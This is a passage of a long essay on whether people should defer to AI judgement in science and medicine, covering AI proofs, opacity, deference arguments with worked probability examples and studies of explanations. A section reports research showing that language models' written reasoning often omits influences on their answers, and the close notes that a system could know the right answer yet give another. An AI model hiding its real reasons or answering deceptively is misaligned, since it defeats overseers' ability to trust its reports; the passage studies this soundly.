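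The 2026 proofs are only weak evidence that AI has good research judgement. The Riemann proof took months of expert-guided work, as Torres notes, so some of the judgement behind it was human. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but that ranking reflects AI judgements of importance, which Lean cannot check as it can the proofs.

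Mathematicians had also decided long ago that the Riemann hypothesis was a problem worth solving, and the checker could reject every failed attempt. A model choosing its own problem has neither advantage, so there is more reason to trust its proof than its judgement about what to prove next.

### Whether a correct answer brings understanding

A discovery can be correct without helping anyone understand the world, and philosophers disagree about how much an AI's opacity is to blame. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent, rather than opacity. Doctors have good independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding. There is much less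 evidence linking face shape to sexual orientation, so a network that predicts one from the other explains little, even if it is accurate.

Räz and Beisbart (2022) reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan's argument holds only for a weak kind of understanding. If understanding something means being able to explain it, they argue, people also need to know how the model gets its answers. AlphaFold's predictions have been tested extensively against real proteins, and biologists have learned a great deal from them, which supports Sullivan's argument. But Räz and Beisbart's objection still applies, because nobody can turn AlphaFold's calculations into an explanation of why a protein chain folds as it does.

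Duede, whose paper on opacity came up earlier, separates discovery from justification. A scientist may get an idea from anywhere, including a dream, as long as independent evidence supports it. The knot theorem fits this account because the network helped mathematicians decide where to look, and the proof then justified the result. The Lean proofs fit it too. The account gives less support to a scientist who uses a model's output directly as evidence, such as an untested protein shape, because the output has no separate justification.

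Messeri and Crockett (2024) worry that scientists who use AI could produce more but understand less, and overestimate how much they understand. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* describes three illusions. Researchers may think they can explain a phenomenon because a model predicts it accurately. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may treat the tools as neutral, although the tools reflect particular viewpoints from their training data and designers.

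A study of about 41 million papers provides some evidence for the second worry. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by about 5%. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and AI may attract people to fields that already have plenty of data, so the figures do not show how much AI contributed to either result. They also do not measure how much scientists believed they understood.

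The Riemann proof is a poor example of the first illusion, because nobody could mistake 17 million lines of code for something they understand. Even without AI, mathematicians have accepted results before understanding them. A presentation from the Lean (2026) project describes how a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified a difficult proof without fully understanding it. The proof was by Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about it and said Lean helped find a way through the "thick jungle" of the argument.

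Messeri and Crockett's concern applies better to fields without such checks, where reading an AI's fluent explanation can feel like understanding. In mathematics, the more likely problem is that people will stop trying to understand a theorem once a computer has confirmed it. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding, and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

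## If a machine is more accurate than you, should you adopt its judgement?

You should normally adopt a more accurate machine's answer to a yes-or-no question, even when it differs from yours. But you shouldn't always adopt the machine's confidence, and you may be right to overrule it if you know an important fact that it lacks.

### Bostrom's argument for deference

Nick Bostrom set out his principle of epistemic deference in *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing how people could choose goals for a machine far more capable than themselves. Since people might choose badly, he considered leaving some of the thinking to the machine. The principle amounts to an argument with two premises:

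1. On most topics, a future superintelligence's beliefs will probably be more likely than ours to be true.
2. If a source's beliefs are more likely than ours to be true, we should defer to that source whenever feasible.

It follows that we should defer to a superintelligence on most topics, whenever feasible.

The premise about superintelligence is nearly true by definition, because Bostrom uses the word to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. The premise about deference is more controversial. It applies to any source more accurate than you, including a present-day program that does only one thing well.

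The premise that a machine is more accurate than you is weakest on questions of value, such as which goals to choose. Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that philosophers disagree about whether moral experts exist and whether anyone should defer to them. An economist may know which policy would raise national income the most without knowing whether raising it matters more than sharing it equally. The case for deference is much stronger on questions of fact, where outcomes can show who was right.

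### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz devised the best-known argument for full deference, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to beliefs. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do. If you follow it in some disagreements and trust yourself in others, you make mistakes at its rate in the first group and at your own higher rate in the second. You therefore do best by following it every time. Zagzebski concludes that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them, a view that philosophers call preemption.

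Suppose a machine gets 90% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question right and you get 70% right. Suppose too that "yes" and "no" are equally common, and that your mistakes are independent of the machine's. Out of 100 questions, you can expect these results:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 63 | 7 |
| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

You and the machine disagree on 34 questions, and the machine is right on 27 of them, or 79%. If you always follow it, you get 90 questions right. If you stick to your own answer in a random half of the disagreements, you get 80, so Raz's argument is correct on this point.

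But your own answer should still affect how confident you are. When you and the machine agree, the answer is right 63 times out of 66, or 95%. You should therefore give the machine's answer every time, with 0.95 confidence when you agree with it and 0.79 when you don't. Someone who always gives the machine's answer with 0.90 confidence is well calibrated overall and has a Brier score of 0.090. Using the two figures improves the score to 0.084.

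The gain depends on your mistakes being independent of the machine's. Suppose instead that you also get wrong every question the machine gets wrong. You would then both be wrong on 10 questions and both right on 70, and only the machine would be right on the other 20. The answers you agreed on would be right 87.5% of the time, which is less than the machine's usual 90%, and the machine would be right every time you disagreed. A network that learned from doctors' diagnoses could easily share some of their mistakes, so a doctor who agrees with it should not automatically feel more confident.

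Lange describes a version of Zagzebski's view for machines, which he calls AI Preemptionism. On this view, once you recognise an AI system as an authority in some domain, its output should replace your own reasons for or against a claim. Lange thinks the track-record argument is especially tempting for AI because some specialised systems are more accurate than any human expert, don't get tired and have no career to protect.

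Worsnip explains another argument for full deference. An ideal reasoner could give an expert's opinion a lot of weight and their own a little, but real people tend to be overconfident, so they may do better by giving their own opinion no weight. The example with 100 questions supports this as a rule of thumb. Weighing your own answer perfectly improves the Brier score by 0.006, while trusting yourself too often can leave you with ten fewer correct answers.

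### Objections to replacing your own reasons

Lange rejects AI Preemptionism because of three objections that philosophers had already raised about human authorities. He thinks all three are stronger for machines.

One objection is that preemption leads to uncritical deference. No authority has considered everything, but a machine's excellent record may lead you to assume that it has already taken your reasons into account. In a standard example, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that if the doctor's word replaces all the patient's own reasons, the patient has no way to recognise that the advice is absurd.

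Defenders of preemption reply that you should stop treating the doctor as an authority. You might be 99% sure that she is an authority on your treatment, but you are even surer that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. This is sensible, but it means that you still use your own knowledge to decide whom to believe. Worsnip adds that Lackey's objection is weaker when nearly all the experts agree, since scientific truths can sound absurd to a layperson. Repeated answers from one AI model probably share the same mistakes, so they don't amount to such a consensus.

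Another objection is that preemption can entrench people in a bad community. Someone who grew up trusting corrupt authorities and sets aside every reason to doubt them may never find out that they are corrupt. Lange argues that AI could make this worse by also shaping what information people see, and that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can warn us about a human expert. That fairly describes an image classifier, but a language model can express doubt and give reasons, even if these don't reflect how it reached its answer. With any system, you need some independent evidence of its accuracy.

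The third objection is that people who defer to a machine lose the grounds for their beliefs. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a network's unexplained diagnosis may end up with a correct belief but no medical reason for it. A human specialist could have explained more of the reasoning to her. This objection concerns the doctor's understanding, and perhaps her ability to notice later mistakes, so it does not show that she would be more accurate if she trusted herself.

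### Deferring by default

The main alternative to preemption is the total evidence view, on which an authority's judgement is strong evidence that you weigh with everything else you know. In Lange's version, you defer to a recognised authority by default, but withhold or reconsider your deference when the system is used outside its validated domain, shows signs of bias, conflicts with another authority or lacks evidence that you have. Outside its validated domain, a system's overall record can be a poor guide to its accuracy, as it was for the retinal model on diseased eyes. If you know which way a system errs, you can correct its answer instead of ignoring it. If two independent sources are each right 90% of the time and contradict each other, each has a 50% chance of being right.

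The condition about conflicting authorities is too narrow. Suppose three colleagues, each right 70% of the time, independently reach the opposite answer to a machine that is right 90% of the time. The odds in favour of the machine's answer are 9 to (7/3)³, or about 9 to 12.7, so it has about a 41% chance of being right. Each colleague is less reliable than the machine, but their agreement is a good reason to overrule it. If they had all learned from the same textbook, their agreement would count for less.

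When none of the four conditions applies, Lange's rule is to defer, as a supporter of preemption would. But he expects few current AI systems to qualify easily as authorities, because an authority needs sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice when something goes wrong. He thinks some specialised systems for medical imaging come close.

People may not need to know how a system works to know when to rely on it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats a technology as a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. Most people know this about a calculator, but it is much harder to know about a program that assesses job applications.

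### When you know something the machine does not

Suppose a machine gives a patient with a fever a 10% chance of having malaria, and you know that the patient has just returned from a region where malaria is common. Patients with malaria are 20 times as likely to have made such a trip as similar patients without malaria. Statisticians call this ratio of 20 the likelihood ratio.

If the machine's calculation left out the trip, you multiply its odds by 20. Odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. But if the calculation already included the trip, the answer is still 10%, because multiplying by 20 would count the trip twice. If you think these two possibilities are equally likely after seeing the machine's answer, your probability should be halfway between 10% and 69%, or about 39%.

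You therefore need to know what information the machine used, even if you can't follow how it reached its judgement. That includes information related to your own evidence. If the machine's data included the patient's prescription for malaria tablets, it already had part of the evidence about the trip, and the likelihood ratio for the rest would be less than 20.

Paul Meehl's example of the cinema-goer with a broken leg is an extreme case of the same calculation. Suppose a formula gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and people who go are a thousand times less likely than others to have just broken a leg. If we learn that this person has just broken a leg, the 9 to 1 odds of going fall to 9 to 1,000, a chance of less than 1%. Overruling the formula is easy to justify because the broken leg is almost decisive and the formula obviously doesn't take it into account.

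Most additional facts are weaker evidence. One with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the chance of malaria from 10% to only 18%. The ratio would have to exceed 9 to make malaria more likely than not. A doctor who treats every unusual detail as decisive will overrule the machine far too often.

The evidence on whether people can recognise the right exceptions is mixed. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives business examples of broken legs, such as a supply shortage or a planned promotion that a sales forecast leaves out. It reports that people in laboratory studies made poor use of extra numerical information and did not learn to give it more weight. They did better with rumours and advice, successfully using what was correct and quickly spotting what was wrong.

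*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews a wider range of studies and concludes that people typically misjudge when and how to depart from an algorithm's advice. For example, judges in several parts of the United States have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which led to more people in jail. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites an experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when their insight was less valuable. People would show this pattern if they gave their own opinion and the algorithm's similar weight every time.

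Experienced staff can sometimes tell when a machine's estimate is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They must have had some useful information besides the score. But the result does not show that most of their overrides were right.

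A person who is less accurate than an algorithm on average can still improve its predictions. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that, when people have information missing from the data, an organisation should ask whether adding their judgement would improve the best algorithm it could feasibly use. The organisation can't find this out by comparing the average accuracy of the people and the algorithm.

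If the machine lacks a fact that you have, the simplest remedy is to give it the fact and ask again. The philosopher Adam Elga similarly recommends believing what a human expert would believe if she also had your evidence. You then don't have to estimate a likelihood ratio yourself. This works only if the machine can accept the fact and use it properly. A network that takes only X-rays, for example, cannot use a patient's travel history.

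### Deferring when you are not sure the machine is better

The philosopher Bokros, whose work Lange cites, tries to settle the dispute by asking which policy has the highest expected accuracy. Bokros counts a source as an authority for you on a claim if you judge its expected accuracy on that claim to be higher than yours would be without it.

This definition answers one common objection to the track-record argument. Lackey suggests that you could beat an authority by deferring except when you are certain that it is wrong. Suppose you can recognise a fifth of the questions on which you are right 98% of the time, while the machine is right 90% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. If you answered that fifth yourself and deferred on the rest, you would be right 91.6% of the time overall. Bokros would reply that the machine was never an authority for you on that fifth, so you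 were never supposed to defer there.

The reply works, but it makes full deference correct partly by definition. That leaves the difficult task of identifying the claims on which the machine is an authority, and you can't do that from a good overall record alone.

Bokros accepts two qualifications to full deference. You can do better than copying an authority if you have new evidence and can evaluate it as well as the authority would. And if you aren't certain that the source is better than you, you should defer only partly. Bokros's formula is

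your new probability = s × the machine's probability + (1 − s) × your old probability

where s is how sure you are that the machine is the better judge of this claim. If the machine gives 90%, you started at 30% and you are 95% sure that the machine is better, your new probability is 87%. If you are only 60% sure, it is 66%. Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is right whenever you have any doubt about the authority, and preemption is right only if you have none. When the doubt is small, the two views give nearly the same answer.

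The formula assumes that you have no relevant evidence that the machine lacks. An average can never be higher than both of the figures being averaged, but in the example with 100 questions, your independent agreement raised the probability to 95%, above the 90% that the machine's record alone would justify. Averaging is therefore reasonable if the machine has already used everything you know, but it ignores information if you reached your answer independently.

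### Letting the machine decide for you

You can also ask whether you would let a machine decide for you before you know its answer. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to compare three rules for deferring to an expert.

The strictest rule, Reflection, tells you to adopt exactly the opinions you learn the expert has. In symbols, it is

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ

where π stands for your probabilities, P for the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of probabilities that the expert might have. If you learn that the expert's probability of rain is 70%, yours becomes 70%.

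Reflection fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose you want to defer to the best forecaster in a group, and Ann is 80% sure that she is the best. If you assume that Ann is the best, you must be 100% sure of it under that assumption. But Reflection also requires you to adopt all of Ann's opinions, including her 80% confidence that she is the best. You can't do both, so you can't use Reflection to defer to a modest expert like Ann.

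New Reflection tells you to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that hers are the expert opinions. Ann would then be 100% sure, so the contradiction disappears. In symbols, it is

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ)

But New Reflection is too weak. Dorst and colleagues imagine that either *a* or *b* is true, and that you think they are equally likely. Whichever is true, the supposed expert gives it a probability of only 20%. If she learned what her own probabilities were, she could work out the truth, and you would then agree with her. You therefore satisfy New Reflection, even though you know that her actual opinions always favour the wrong answer and you would not let her place your bets.

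Total trust lies between the two. It requires that if you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least a certain number, your estimate should also be at least that number:

E<sub>π</sub>(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here X is the quantity, E(X) is the expert's estimate of it, E<sub>π</sub> is your estimate and t is any threshold. If you trust the expert only on a single question, you also need the same condition with "at most" in place of "at least".

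Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when you would be willing to base any decision on the expert's probabilities instead of your own. They also prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure, such as the Brier score. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends the accuracy result to measures that score all of an expert's estimates together.

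Total trust does not require you to copy the expert's figures. Suppose, for example, that a machine gives the chance of rain as 90%, 60% or 20%, each equally often, and that it rains on 95%, 55% and 15% of those days, respectively. Without the machine, your best estimate for any day is the average of these rates, 55%. You can buy a bet for 0.58 that pays 1 if it rains.

| Machine's forecast | How often it rains | Average gain if you bet | Decision using the machine's figure | Decision using the true rate |
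|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.37 | Bet | Bet |
| 60% | 55% | −0.03 | Bet | Don't bet |
| 20% | 15% | −0.43 | Don't bet | Don't bet |

If you rely on your own estimate of 55%, you never buy the bet, so you gain 0. If you use the machine's forecasts unchanged, you gain 0.37 on a third of the days and lose 0.03 on another third, for an average gain of 0.113 a day. If you correct the forecasts first, you avoid the loss and gain an average of 0.123 a day. The Brier scores, where lower is better, give the same ranking: 0.248 for your own estimate, 0.143 for the machine's forecasts and 0.141 for the corrected ones.

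You would be right to delegate the decision to the machine if the only alternative was to rely on your own estimate. Correcting the machine's forecast would be even better, but you need a lot of data to know how to correct it. For example, with the same error rates as in the earlier calculation about a single weak cue, you would need about 760 days with a 60% forecast to establish that it rains on 55% of them. If your record is short, you might do better to use the machine's figures as they are.

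Handing over a decision also requires the machine to act in line with your values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that accuracy and willingness to delegate are no longer equivalent when values differ. Suppose the machine's designers built it to add 0.40 to the value of every bet it places. It will then bet even when its forecast is 20%, because 0.20 plus 0.40 is more than the price of 0.58. You would lose 0.03 a day on average by delegating, although its forecasts are as accurate as before. You could still profit from those forecasts by making the decision yourself.

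### Where the rival views give different advice

Preemption and the total evidence view often lead to the same action. The table applies a strict version of preemption to the examples above. In this version, you adopt the machine's answer and confidence as your own.

| Situation | Strict preemption | Total evidence view |
|---|---|---|
| You independently reach the opposite answer | Machine's answer, 90% | Machine's answer, 79% |
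| You independently reach the same answer | Shared answer, 90% | Shared answer, 95% |
| The machine has already used your fact about the trip | Malaria, 10% | Malaria, 10% |
| The machine lacks that fact | Malaria, 10% | Malaria, 69% |
| It rains on 55% of the days with a 60% forecast | Rain, 60% | Rain, 55% |

A difference in confidence matters when an action is worthwhile only above a certain probability. Suppose a risky treatment is worthwhile only if the diagnosis is at least 85% certain. A doctor who follows strict preemption would treat every patient whom the machine diagnoses with the disease. On the total evidence view, she would treat only the patients she had also diagnosed with it independently, and order another test for the rest.

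The table's largest disagreement, over the missing fact, mostly disappears under Bokros's version of full deference. Once you know about the trip and how to take it into account, you can do better than copying the machine, and both sides can accept 69%.

They can still disagree about what rule to give people who are bad at recognising such cases. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling a machine on a yes-or-no question helps only if you are right in more than half of the cases where you do it. In the example with 100 questions, random overrides would be right only 21% of the time. A hospital could measure the real figure by recording doctors' answers before they see the machine's, then counting how often their overrides are correct. If the figure is below half, the hospital should tell doctors to follow the machine's answer and report any fact it may have missed. If it is well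 above half, requiring doctors always to defer would make the hospital's diagnoses worse.

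## Does it matter that nobody can follow the machine's reasons?

It depends on what people use the machine for. A good test record is enough for choosing which patients to send for a scan, even if nobody can follow the machine's reasons. Reasons matter more when somebody wants to contest a decision, or when conditions may have changed since people tested the machine.

### Opacity that effort can remove

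A customer may not know why a bank's program refused a loan simply because the bank keeps the program secret. Publishing the program would help, as would teaching the customer statistics, but neither would let anyone follow a large neural network from input to output.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) distinguishes the essential opacity described earlier from a milder kind. A process is epistemically opaque to you at a given time if you don't know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if you could never know all of this.

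"Never" here refers to human limits, not logical impossibility. Suppose a network does a billion multiplications to classify one photograph, and a person can do one every ten seconds. A thousand people working without a break could check the answer in about four months. If a language model does a million times as many multiplications to answer a question, the same people would need more than 300,000 years. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* accordingly treats opacity as a matter of degree.

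Opacity also comes from the method used to answer a question, not from the question itself. Humphreys writes about simulations that scientists run because they can't solve the equations exactly, and he accepts that an exact solution would remove the opacity. Similarly, the formula that predicts sex from seven retinal measurements is easy to follow, although the more accurate networks are not.

### The case for relying on a tested record

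The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared this to an espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. On this view, scientists may believe a simulation they can't follow if they have good evidence that it is reliable. The evidence can come from four sources:

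- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result;
- the record of earlier successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

Each source has to be reliable too. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers can go wrong if the program that generates them is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends, but the same is true of the checks on a microscope.

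Robustness analysis is less convincing for machine learning. Durán and Formanek's example is two epidemic simulations, one of individual Italians and the other of whole populations. Agreement between the simulations is informative because they work so differently, but two networks trained on the same X-rays may agree only because they learned the same shortcut.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and warns against relying on accuracy alone. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from others, and its AUC was 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than guessing, which they took as evidence that the original result was real. But random labels would also make any shortcut useless, so this check could not rule out that the network had used one.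 Durán argues that Wu and Zhang had no justification for calling anyone a criminal because of their face, however accurate the network was.

A reliabilist therefore needs some knowledge of the subject as well as test scores. If a finding seems implausible, that is a reason to test it harder but not enough to reject it, since eye specialists would once have found it implausible that a retina reveals a person's sex.

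The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already works without the explanations critics demand from AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other breast cancer operations, because of a theory that this would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London concludes that regulators should approve an AI system only for the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases.

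The history of scurvy shows the weakness of relying on a track record without an explanation. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) recounts how the naval surgeon James Lind showed in an eighteenth-century trial that lemons were an effective remedy. The British navy gave all its sailors a daily ration from 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Boiling the juice, storing it in copper and replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes had all made it much less effective. Lind's trial was sound, but it did not show why lemons worked, so the navy could not predict which changes would weaken the remedy. The failures made sense only after scientists identified vitamin C in the 1930s.

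### The case that a record is not enough

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that even an accurate AI system is not an expert, because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They think a person who has properly mastered a system can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the Zurich ethics institute IBME, they allow AI by itself only a weak authority in certain contexts.

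Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and human experts against a similar objection from Boisseau. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which doesn't require AI to be an expert. This seems right if authority means being better placed to reach the truth, because a system can be better placed without understanding anything. But understanding helps when a case is unlike earlier ones. A cardiologist who knows why a sign indicates disease can often work out whether it still does in a patient with an unusual heart.

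Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a different objection. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, so they have to trust them. Trust in this sense is more than reliance, because it can be betrayed as well as disappointed, and only people can betray you. Until recently, this worked for instruments too, because a biologist who didn't know how a microscope worked could trust the engineers who did, and they could take responsibility for it. But nobody, including the developers, understands an essentially opaque network well enough to take full responsibility for it.

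One reply is that people can be responsible for a system without following its calculations. A developer can answer for the training data, the tests and the warnings about where the system fails, as a drug company answers for a drug that nobody fully understands. Koskinen would object that a system can also make trade-offs that nobody knowingly chose. For example, a network might miss more disease in one group of patients than in another. Testing can reveal this, and somebody can then take responsibility for it, but only if the testers thought to compare those groups. Koskinen's argument gives scientists a reason to look for such trade-offs and shows that the usual theory of trust in science doesn't cover AI, but it doesn't show that scientists are wrong to rely on well-tested systems.

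### Whether human experts are easier to follow

Most patients can't follow a cardiologist's reasoning, and cardiologists can't observe what happens in their own brains. London adds that people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold machines to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers don't meet either.

Koskinen replies that scientists accept a claim because of evidence that others can examine, not because of what went on in someone's head. A chemist may start with a hunch she can't explain, but she still has to publish that evidence. If the only evidence for a claim is a network's output, there may be nothing comparable to publish. Like Duede, Koskinen doesn't object to using a network to suggest an idea that people then confirm in some other way.

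The comparison with experts holds for the individual patient, who may not be able to follow a cardiologist's reasoning either, but other cardiologists can follow much of it and object to it. The patient can also ask the cardiologist whether she considered a particular medicine, and may learn something from the answer.

People's mistakes are also often easier to recognise than a machine's. Koskinen describes a printed patch, designed by Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. Anyone who looks at the picture will catch that error. But people can't catch a network's errors this way when it uses a pattern they can't see.

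### Whether a model's stated reasoning is accurate

Unlike image classifiers, language models can answer questions about their reasons, but the answers are useful only if they reflect what produced the output.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model changes its answer to B, its reasoning should mention the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, described such influences significantly better than other models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the written reasoning of openly downloadable reasoning models acknowledged the hint's influence 69.7% or 82.6% of the time, depending on who or what judged it.

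Suppose a hint influences half of a model's answers, and the model mentions the hint at those two rates when it had an influence and never when it didn't. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint then leaves a 23% or 15% chance that the hint affected the answer. The explanation is informative, but you couldn't rely on it to rule out an improper influence.

Another test removes steps from the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. In o4-mini, a model trained to reason, the answer changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of the six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions.

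The paper calls reasoning "decorative" when the steps make so little difference. That may be too harsh, because a doctor with three good reasons for a diagnosis would still make it without one of them. We can't tell from this test whether the low figure for medical questions means that the model had several sufficient reasons or that it had settled on the answer before writing any.

Both methods examine reasons that people can put into words. Because researchers plant the hint themselves, they can check whether a model mentions it. They have no list of the faint cues a model may have picked up in training, so a good score on these tests doesn't show that the model's explanations would mention those cues.

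### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

In most recent experiments, explaining an AI's advice has mainly made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation should make them more likely to accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations improved people's decisions slightly but did not help them override the system when it was wrong. Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one based on its specifications. They followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had designed the study so that the advice was no more likely to be right in those cases.

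Accuracy can rise in this way without anyone getting better at spotting errors. Suppose people follow yes-or-no advice 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and the advice is right 75% of the time. They will be right 60% of the time. If an explanation persuades them to follow the advice 80% of the time, they will be right 65% of the time. If they always followed it, they would be right 75% of the time, even without an explanation.

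*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate. People who saw only the AI's predictions already followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones, and adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI who had first chosen the right answer switched to the wrong one 73.3% of the time when wrong advice came with a written explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not change how often people followed wrong advice, although people judged them more helpful than no explanation.

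Explanations do help when they give people information they lacked. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. Explanations helped people detect deceptive writing, but made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. In that task, people could already see almost everything the explanations showed them.

Evidence that people can check seems especially useful. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that linked its claims about data to the analysis behind them. People rated its false claims as less accurate when they had these links than when they had computer code or no explanation.

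Doctors may benefit from explanations too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also warns that reassuring explanations can lead to overreliance. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an explanation that only approximates a system's workings can make doctors and AI together more accurate.

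All these methods are less useful when people can't see the pattern. Someone can check a claim about data by following a link to its source, but a doctor can't use a heat map of a retina to check a prediction if she can't see the cue in the highlighted area.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) gives a more practical reason to provide explanations. Doctors may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they can't. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time alone. If they used a system that is right 90% of the time, but only for half their patients, their overall accuracy would rise to 82.5%. If they always used one that is right 85% of the time, it would rise to 85%. But if the doctors' reluctance is unfounded, persuading them to use the more accurate system would be better still.

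### Which uses need reasons

Test results show how often a program is right about people in general. To contest its judgement, a defendant needs to know which facts it used, in case one is false, and whether correcting that fact would change the result. Neither requires following the calculation. An independent examiner could correct the false fact, run the program again and compare the results, which is more dependable than asking a language model to explain its answer. The examiner needs access to the program, so a court or bank that keeps it secret prevents a useful check.

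A defendant may also object that a fact shouldn't count even if it predicts well. For example, many people would object if a court decided whom to jail using a model like the one that predicted judges' decisions from mug shots. They could object without knowing which facial features the model used.

Reasons also help people anticipate when a system's track record will stop being a good guide. London discusses a network, described by Caruana and colleagues, that rated people with asthma as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The rating was correct because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used it to decide who could go home, it would have withdrawn the care that made the rating correct. London recommends using a system only for the decision it was tested on. That would have prevented this mistake, but hospitals can also change their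 treatments without realising that a prediction depends on them. Asthma was at least named in the patients' records, whereas a similar dependence hidden in the pixels of an X-ray would be much harder to notice.

If results arrive quickly, people can monitor them instead of following the machine's reasons. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculations, a hospital would need about 85 cases to detect that a system's accuracy had fallen from 90% to 80%. For a diagnosis that a scan confirms within days, that might take a week or two. The hospital would also have to scan some patients whom the system rated healthy, to find the cases it missed. For a prediction about the next five years, the evidence would take at least five years to arrive.

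Medical reviewers make a similar distinction. Blackman's 2025 review finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A review cited in *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* accepts opaque systems for low-risk screening but calls for detailed reasons before high-risk treatment. It also matters whether errors would be noticed. A well-tested system may be the safest guide to a dangerous treatment if its errors show up quickly, while low-risk predictions could be wrong for years if nobody follows them up.

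## How can a judgement be trusted when nobody can check it?

People can't confirm such a judgement, but they can gather evidence about the system that made it and catch some of its mistakes. No current method would reliably expose a system that was consistently wrong, or one that found the right answer but gave a different one.

An AI's track record comes from questions whose answers people eventually learned. In mathematics a proof checker can verify a proof, and in forecasting people can wait for the outcome. Deference matters most where neither is possible, as when a government asks what a policy will do over fifty years.

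### From checked questions to unchecked ones

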